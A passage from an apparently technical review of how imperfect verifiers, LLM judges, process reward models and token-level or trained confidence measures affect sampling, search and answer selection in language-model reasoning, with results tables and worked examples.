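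Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. They gave a correct program a value of 1, varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0 to 8, and replayed 200 stored samples per problem in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across their settings, the best limit was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the problems.

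They also fitted a model with two levels of difficulty, like the one above, to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solved the easy 58% of problems with probability 0.87 and the hard 42% with probability 0.13, and the tests had a ρ+ of 25%. With these values, the best limit on attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2, and zero if it is 10.

The size of the effect depends on the generator as well as on the penalty for accepting a wrong program. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so the limit on useful attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

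There is some evidence of the same problem in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a generator needed before the verifier accepted an answer. Human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted answers and found a higher share of wrong ones where the generator had needed more attempts. LLM judges that re-examined the answers underestimated that share. Bayes' rule predicts the increase. If the verifier accepts about one attempt in N, roughly N × (1 − p)ρ+ of the accepted answers are wrong. With a ρ+ of 5% and a small p, about half of the answers that take ten attempts to pass would be wrong.

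Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second generator. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B both had success rates below 5% on the same 38 of 128 MATH problems. Dividing the samples between the two models raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

### Extra judges and higher scores

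Since the ceiling depends on the verifier, better verdicts could raise it. One way to try to improve them is to have several LLM judges assess the same answer and take the majority vote. However, the ceiling falls if adding judges increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

Iyengar tested this with eight judges and answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, moving from one judge call to a majority vote of nine raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, and overall success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly repeated their shared mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted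 a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and success rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 with 64. A system's designer has to test the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong to tell which case applies.

Best-of-N instead returns the highest-scoring of N answers, rather than accepting any answer that passes. As N grows, its accuracy approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the verifier's average precision. Iyengar compared the two approaches using a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

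Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest verifier score, so an unusually large scoring error can put a wrong answer on top. Search is exposed to such errors at every step because it also relies on the highest scores.

### Search guided by step scores

Resampling generates a full trace on every attempt, even when the first line is wrong. Step-level beam search tries to avoid this waste. The generator proposes several next steps, a verifier scores each partial trace, and the search keeps only the few with the highest scores. The generator then extends each of these traces in several ways, and the process repeats until the traces are complete.

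For the equation √(y − 1) = 4, the generator might propose y − 1 = 16, which is right, and y − 1 = 8, which is wrong. A perfect verifier would always score the correct step higher. A real verifier's score is the step's true promise plus some error, and the more wrong steps there are, the more likely one of them has an error large enough to rank it first. Picking the highest score therefore favours steps that the verifier overrates. If the search discards every trace containing the correct step, it cannot return to that step.

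In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared search guided by imperfect verifiers with independent sampling, matching the number of complete traces that each returned. Their generators were versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B that they had trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, or on MATH. The verifiers were a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome value model, which estimates the probability that a partial trace will lead to the right answer.

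Search was clearly better with one trace but worse in every setting with 32. The table gives the percentage-point difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, where Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 trace | Value model, 32 traces | PRM, 1 trace | PRM, 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
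| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The losses were generally larger on harder problems, which are the ones search is supposed to help with. They were also larger when the problems were unlike the training data. For the value model on Level 5 problems, the loss rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points when training left out that level. The comparison also gave search the advantage of more computation for the same number of complete traces, because search generated eight candidates at each step for every trace it kept.

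To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by the value model. They counted a partial trace as promising if at least one of several completions reached the right answer, using four completions on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator produced one or more promising traces at some step, but the search discarded them all. As the number of candidate first steps increased to as many as 256, more problems had at least one promising candidate, but the verifier's success in keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

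Coverage favors independent sampling here, because it gives credit for a right answer that a real system might be unable to pick out from 31 others. The results apply most directly where a reliable final check exists, such as a proof checker. They do not show that search returns a worse single answer, and at one trace it returned a better one. Yu and colleagues tested only small verifiers, and the labels used to train the PRM were noisy. They also found that a selection rule with some randomness, an approach discussed in a later section, discarded fewer promising traces.

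#### A theorem about overrated steps

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, give a mathematical account of this failure, which they call over-optimisation. They divide the partial traces at each step into V viable ones, which can still reach the right answer, and D dead ends. The PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest advantage, before noise, that any viable trace has over any dead end. If the search keeps only the top-scoring trace, then for any number λ,

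P(search keeps a dead end) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable trace stays below λ. The second is the probability that the noise on at least one dead end exceeds Γ + λ, which is enough to beat them all.

Suppose every viable trace has a true advantage over dead ends of one standard deviation of the verifier's noise. A single dead end will outscore a viable trace 24% of the time. With seven dead ends, at least one will outscore it 61% of the time, and with 31, at least one will do so 83% of the time, even though the verifier is equally accurate in every case.

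Generating more candidates can still help. If one candidate in eight is viable, going from 8 candidates to 32 raises the number of viable ones from one to four, and the probability of keeping a dead end falls from 61% to about 50%. Joo and Klabjan note that, in general, extra candidates help only if the gain in viable traces outweighs the added risk of overrating a dead end. A weak generator, which produces few viable steps, is therefore a poor match for a noisy PRM.

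The errors also build up with depth. If the search has a 95% chance of keeping a viable trace at each step, it has a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps and a 21% chance after thirty. This buildup occurs even under Joo and Klabjan's assumption that scores become no noisier as the answer gets closer. Keeping w traces instead of one makes failure less likely, because at least w dead ends must then outscore every viable trace, but it does not remove the problem.

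The theorem assumes that search cannot recover once it has lost every viable trace. This fits generators that never revisit a step, but is less accurate for reasoning models that notice and correct mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the noise on different traces is independent. In practice, a PRM that overrates one trace will probably overrate similar ones, and a beam can fill up with near-copies of the same mistake.

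Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, addresses these shared errors. It selects the set of m traces with the largest value of

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of their pairwise similarities)

The similarities range from 0 to 1 and come from the PRM's internal representation of each trace. The sum includes each trace's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts each pair twice. B sets how much error in the scores the search allows for. Joo and Klabjan prove that if similar traces have similar errors in a precise sense, then the subtracted term is the largest total error the selected set could have. Maximin search therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed score.

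Suppose the search must keep two traces and B is 0.5. The top two score 0.90 and 0.88 but are nearly identical, so their total is 1.78 minus 0.5 × √4, or 0.78. Replacing the second trace with an unrelated one that scores 0.70 gives 1.60 minus 0.5 × √2, or 0.89. Ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies, while maximin search would keep the unrelated pair. In practice, the method estimates B for each problem from the variation in step scores and needs no extra training.

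The experiments used two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved with budgets of 16 and 64 traces.

| Method | Qwen, 16 | Qwen, 64 | Phi, 16 | Phi, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2 | 76.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary PRM-guided beam search | 72.4 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
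| Maximin search | 76.8 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 70.2 |

Ordinary beam search was no better than best-of-N in three of the four columns. Maximin search beat ordinary beam search in all four, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and had the best or joint best result in 14 of the 16 combinations of generator, benchmark and budget. But its lead over best-of-N on MATH-500 was 2 points or less in three columns. On the AIME competition papers, which have only 30 problems each, the differences often amount to one or two problems. Maximin search makes better use of a noisy PRM, but these results do not show whether step-by-step guidance is worthwhile for stronger generators.

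### When a verifier helps

On any one problem, a verifier raises precision above the generator's own accuracy whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Most verifiers do, but the size of the gain depends on the combination of generator, verifier and task.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Their main verifier results come from 21 post-trained models in the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. To check that this predicts real improvement, they ran rejection sampling with 144 pairs of models. The predictions matched the measured gains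 more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging another family's. Training for reasoning widened this difference in both Qwen families, making models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and better at judging other families' answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, and a likely reason is that they had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

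Lu and colleagues also used a separate embedding model to measure how similar the generator's and verifier's solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Among pairs from different model families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller gain. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that solves problems differently from the generator.

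That advice is plausible, but generator strength may explain part of the pattern. A strong Qwen3 model judging itself evaluates answers from a strong generator, whereas many of the answers it judges from other families come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. The averages across families do not separate this effect from that of similarity.

Gains also depended on the task, and were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logical satisfiability problems than on questions that test knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but even a strong model may add little as a judge of science questions when it does not know the relevant facts, because it cannot confirm them.

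In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured how generator strength affects verification. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so ρ+, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers, rose from 32% to 83%. Acceptance can therefore multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one. Weaker generators more often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

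When the verifier gives a score, part of this effect may come from the threshold. Iyengar compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The threshold should therefore be reset when the generator changes, but this isn't possible with a fixed test suite, which has no threshold to adjust.

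Problem difficulty mainly affected how often judges accepted correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. They make more mistakes on hard problems, which leads them to reject correct answers. On the hardest group of problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. Better judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of judges' accuracy on correct answers and their accuracy on incorrect ones levelled off at about 65%, however good the judge was at solving problems.

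These patterns can favour a cheaper generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Stroebl and colleagues found a stricter limit on weak models, but their verifier was a test suite with limited coverage, whereas here the verifier was a stronger model that caught more of the weaker generator's mistakes.

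A cheaper judge can also sometimes replace an expensive one, but mostly where neither helps much. Qwen2.5-7B judged nearly as well as GPT-4o on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong generators, where filtering with either judge raised accuracy by about 10 points at most.

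## How a model's confidence is measured and what it tracks

Judges have the most trouble with strong generators, whose wrong answers read much like their right ones. The generator's own computation may also contain signs of error. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so some confidence measures need almost no extra computation. Others need extra text, extra samples or a second, small model.

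### Token probabilities

Token confidence measures how concentrated the model's predictions are at one position in a trace. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, compute it from the k likeliest tokens at position i:

C_i = −(1/k) × [log P_i(1) + log P_i(2) + … + log P_i(k)]

Here P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th likeliest token, and k is 20.

Because of the minus sign, improbable tokens raise the score. A peaked distribution therefore scores high, since it leaves little probability for the alternatives. Suppose k is 4 and the logarithms are natural. If the model gives four tokens 25% each, the score is 1.39. If it gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the score is 3.46, because each 1% token adds 4.61 to the sum in brackets (ignoring signs), while the 97% token adds only 0.03.

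The score therefore depends mostly on the probabilities of the other candidate tokens. If those were 2.97%, 0.02% and 0.01% instead, the score would rise to 5.32, even though the top token would still have 97%. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) point out in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* that the formula also ignores which token the model actually drew, so drawing an unlikely token from a peaked distribution does not lower the score at that position.

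Older measures do use the drawn tokens. The average log-probability of a trace with n tokens is

(1/n) × Σ log p(y_i)

where p(y_i) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position i. Perplexity is the exponential of minus this number, so the two rank traces identically, with low perplexity meaning high confidence. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible tokens, measures how spread out the distribution is, and its negative can serve as a confidence score.

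Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a measure that uses the whole vocabulary of V tokens:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_i(j))

This is the average distance between a uniform distribution and the model's own, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals token confidence with k = V, averaged over the trace, minus the constant log V. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the flat distribution above would score 0 and the first peaked one 2.08.

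Kang and colleagues compared these measures by sampling up to 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each LiveBench-Math problem and choosing the most confident one by each measure. Only self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples. The other measures levelled off or got worse after 16, and they tended to favour longer responses. On MATH problems, perplexity also gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer, often because the model was repeating itself and repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty avoided this fault but was still a modest guide to correctness. On the MATH test set, the most self-certain of 64 responses was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% for a single response without random sampling and 63.4% for majority voting.

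### Stated confidence and agreement

Verbalised confidence needs only a prompt that asks for a probability along with the answer. The model can give the number straight away or first write a short analysis of what might be wrong. The number's reliability varies greatly between models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, and a calibration error of 0.53. The newer reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested on mathematics had an average AUROC of 0.71 from a single sample.

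Agreement was 0.6 for the five traces in the first section, which ended in 17, 17, 17, 9 and 15. Semantic entropy extends agreement to free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy of the groups. Its simplest form, which counts samples, gives the five traces an entropy of 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if they all agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

Each extra sample requires generating a full reasoning trace. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) attributes semantic entropy's success to the extra tokens it uses to explore what the model might answer. It also cites studies in which a longer reasoning trace improved the calibration of stated and token-level confidence, so a single sample may provide some of the benefit.

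### Probes on internal states

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) cites earlier studies in which confidence measures that use a model's internals tended to outperform those that use only its text. A probe learns from examples which internal patterns accompany errors, instead of relying on a fixed formula.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) introduced the uncertainty head, a design for detecting false claims in generated text. A first layer compresses features taken from the language model. A small transformer then processes them, with a marker on each token that belongs to the claim being tested. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a probability. Training changes only the head, so the language model's output stays the same.

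Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, applied such heads, each with fewer than 10 million parameters, to single reasoning steps. They trained the heads on about 32,000 traces of mathematics problems, with each step labelled right or wrong by either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself. The table shows how well different scores found wrong steps in traces from Qwen3-8B, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Higher is better, and random scores give roughly the share of steps that are wrong. The heads and the PRMs were trained mainly on mathematics, so the planning and general questions test whether they transfer.

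| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Self-certainty | 0.156 | 0.401 | 0.309 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| Head, labels from the generator | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |

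The heads performed almost as well as a PRM more than 750 times their size, doing worse on mathematics but slightly better on other tasks. The training-free measures were only a little better than random, which suggests that the generator's internal states contain much more information about errors than these simple formulas extract. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels, which could favour the head trained on its labels, but the head trained on the generator's own labels did just as well. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels about 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset.

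The advantage mostly disappeared when the scores were used to choose among five or ten complete traces. Average accuracy was 62.8% with the better head and 61.5% with the best PRMs, compared with 59.8% for a single trace. But selecting by the probability of the generated text, which needs no training, gave 62.7%, and taking the trace with the fewest steps gave 61.9%. One trip-planning dataset, on which short traces did unusually well, explains much of this.

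Speed is a clearer benefit. The heads ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the PRMs in beam search, according to *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an account from MBZUAI, a university involved in the work.

### What the measures need

| Measure | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the top k tokens | Almost none |
| Self-certainty or entropy | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Almost none |
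| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or more with a written analysis |
| Agreement | Final answers | One full trace for each extra sample |
| Probe | Internal states | A small model, plus training it once |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all five measures, but customers of commercial services often cannot. *SELFDOUBT*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, says that proprietary reasoning services expose neither the probabilities of reasoning tokens nor logits, the raw scores behind them. Providers can change what they offer, so this needs checking for each service. Customers of a service with these restrictions cannot use the first two measures or probes, which leaves the more expensive or less consistent ones.

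*SELFDOUBT* instead proposes using the ratio of signs of doubt to signs of explicit checking in the trace. Doubt alone seems a poor guide, since Jin and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" often appear in correct traces as well as incorrect ones. The ratio might do better because it also accounts for whether the model followed up its doubts, but it requires a service that shows the reasoning text.

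### Confidence over the course of a trace

A single average does not show how confidence changes while the model works. Jin and colleagues compared token confidence in correct and incorrect traces on mathematics problems, using 12,060 traces from DeepSeek-R1-8B and 8,354 from Qwen3-32B. About 70% of the traces were correct.

| Model | Part of trace | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
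| DeepSeek-R1-8B | First 30% | 16.61 | 16.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Last 30% | 17.00 | 15.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | First 30% | 17.86 | 18.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | Last 30% | 17.01 | 15.81 |

Wrong traces started out slightly more confident than right ones, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek. By the end, right traces were clearly more confident. Confidence in DeepSeek's right traces rose, with a sharp jump in the last 5%, while Qwen's confidence fell in both right and wrong traces, but further in wrong ones. A rule such as "stop if confidence is falling" would therefore misjudge many of Qwen's right answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable estimate of correctness, though they use its pattern over the trace to decide what the system should do next.

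These are averages over many problems, and wrong traces come disproportionately from hard ones, so problem difficulty may explain some of the gap at the end.

Liu and colleagues examined the pattern in more detail with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, and sampled 128 traces per question. They then trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace was correct from its sequence of token confidences, without the question or the text. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

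Confidence in a 64-token window generally predicted correctness better the closer the window was to the end of the trace, and the last part of a trace was usually more useful than an opening part of the same length. NeuralConf also beat a simple average over the final tokens, so how confidence changes over the sequence matters as well as its average level.

But the network added little when it had to distinguish between traces for the same question. Weighting each trace's vote by its NeuralConf score raised accuracy over plain majority voting by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, or about one or two of the 300 test questions on each benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that voting is too coarse a test to show the signal's full value. Alternatively, much of the signal may reflect the question's difficulty, which is the same for every trace in a vote.

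How well confidence predicts correctness also depends on the task and the size of the model. On ReClor, a multiple-choice reading test with plausible wrong options, a coherent argument can easily lead to the wrong choice. Confidence on this test predicted correctness only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but considerably better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Reasoning or fluency

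Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is to the model, and predictable text may contain bad reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Fluency?* that confidence scores mostly reflect fluency. They sampled ten traces per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic, and selected the trace with the best self-certainty, log-likelihood or entropy. They then disrupted the links between steps, recomputed the scores and selected again. If the scores depended on those links, the selected answers should have become much less accurate.

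The disruptions took five forms:

- Masking hid the earlier steps while the model scored each one. A harsher version also hid the question.
- A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, computed the scores instead of the full-sized one.
- Shuffling put the sentences of the trace in random order.
- Paraphrasing had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each sentence separately.
- Truncation removed the later part of the trace.

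In the paper's appendix, self-certainty selected a correct answer 58.6% of the time on average across the models and benchmarks. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 57.3% after shuffling and 56.2% with the weak evaluator. Paraphrasing, tested only with Qwen on MATH-500, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In the same setting, selection often worked about as well with only the opening part of a trace as with the whole trace.

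The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For example, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is 36% in the main tables but over 96% in the appendix. When the earlier steps were masked, the main table shows average losses of 0.2 to 2.3 points, but the text reports a gain for Qwen and a loss of 6.9% for Phi.

A small loss in accuracy can also mean that most of the benefit of selection is gone, and the tables don't give the accuracy of picking a trace at random, which is needed to measure that benefit. When traces were selected by self-certainty, shuffling lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 by 6 points, from 52.2% to 46.2%. In earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues, selecting by self-certainty from eight responses by the same model improved accuracy on MATH by only about 5.5 points. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that shuffling could have removed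 most of the benefit. Qwen lost nothing on MATH-500, but it was right about 98% of the time there, so the choice of trace hardly mattered. The paraphrasing and truncation tests also used Qwen on MATH-500, so they have the same limitation.

The experiments therefore show that confidence scores can work without much access to the logic of a trace on at least some tasks, but not that the scores never use it. Kang and colleagues give an example in which an error in the first step lowered self-certainty in the later, correct calculations, though this is a single pair of traces. Kim and Kim tried to isolate the contribution of logic by subtracting half the masked score from the ordinary one. They report that this improved selection, but their table shows the new score doing slightly worse than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks when the traces were intact.

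A wrong solution can still have high average confidence. For example, a trace might double the 4 in √(y − 1) = 4 instead of squaring it, and write y − 1 = 8. The next line, y = 9, follows from that, so the model may write it with high confidence. Even if the model was hesitant at the wrong step, one such step has little effect on the average over a long trace. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators often make errors of this kind, and judges tend to miss them. A confidence score and an LLM judge may therefore both approve the same wrong answer, so a system that combines them can't assume that their errors are independent.

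### How training changes the signal

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by overstating its confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty for getting it wrong:

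reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% and 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The model's average reward is largest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but 0.27 if it states 90%.

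Not every penalty for miscalibration has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would have a reason to give wrong answers on purpose.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA or mathematics. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answer is right. Answer probability is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

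| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
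| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

After ordinary RLVR, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was lower than the base model's on its training tasks, where accuracy had also risen sharply. On other tasks, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics.

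RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics, the separate classifier still ranked answers better, but it required a second large model. A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78. However, its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

The RLCR reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error only from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its output from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

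RLCR's calibration was much weaker outside its training domain, where its average error was 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics. The model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The checker also limits what RLCR can teach. Since c comes from the checker, the best q is the probability that the checker will accept the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. If a checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time would learn to state a confidence of about 77%.

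In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether calibration is the right target when a system has to decide which answers to return. They trained the same model on HotpotQA with RLCR and got a calibration error of only 0.05, but its confidence discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. On questions where all the methods they compared were right or all were wrong, RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones.

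Their alternative, RLSR, rewards the ranking directly. It pools a batch of N answers, orders them from least to most confident, and gives the answer in position r the weight

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

The model gains this weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. In a batch of four, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from the least to the most confident answer.

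On HotpotQA, the most confident 10% of answers were right 66.0% of the time with RLSR, 53.5% with RLCR and 45.5% with RLVR. But RLSR's calibration error was 0.24, much worse than RLCR's. RLSR's gain in ranking was smaller on mathematics, where its most confident 10% of answers were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for RLCR. Rescaling the confidence scores after training can improve calibration, but it cannot produce RLSR's gain in ranking because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

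Luo and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models on medical exam questions, using separate questions to set each model's confidence threshold so that it reached at least 75% accuracy. Of the 1,273 test questions, RLSR answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 of those right (78.9%), while RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). The models answered too few questions to show that either method is more accurate at these thresholds.

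## Choosing among sampled answers by confidence alone

When a model samples several answers to the same problem, its confidence can help choose among them without a verifier. A system can give confident traces more weight in a vote, or leave the least confident ones out.

Suppose a model writes ten traces. Six reach the same wrong answer, each with a token confidence of 14, and four reach the right answer, each with a confidence of 17. Majority voting returns the wrong answer. Weighting each vote by its confidence still returns the wrong answer, by 84 (6 × 14) to 68 (4 × 17). Keeping only the four most confident traces returns the right answer.

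Weighting fails here because the two confidence levels are too close. A vote at 17 counts only 1.21 times as much as one at 14, so the right answer would need more than 45% of the traces to win. Filtering uses only the order of the scores, so even a small gap can change the result. This also makes filtering riskier, because it would have discarded a correct majority if the six traces at 14 had been right and the four at 17 wrong.

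### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, combined weighting and filtering in a method called DeepConf. It uses the token-confidence formula from the previous section. Because a whole-trace average can hide a brief lapse in confidence, DeepConf also scores parts of the trace:

- Group confidence is the average over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens.
- Bottom-10% confidence is the average of the least confident tenth of these windows.
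- Lowest group confidence is the score of the least confident window.
- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

The offline version generates all the traces, ranks them by one of these measures, keeps the top 10% or 90%, and takes a confidence-weighted vote.

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on four mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. They also tested three of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. Each model wrote 4,096 traces per problem, and each run drew 512 of these at random. Averaging the results over 64 runs removes much of the noise from sampling, but a single AIME or HMMT problem can still change a score by up to 3.3 percentage points.

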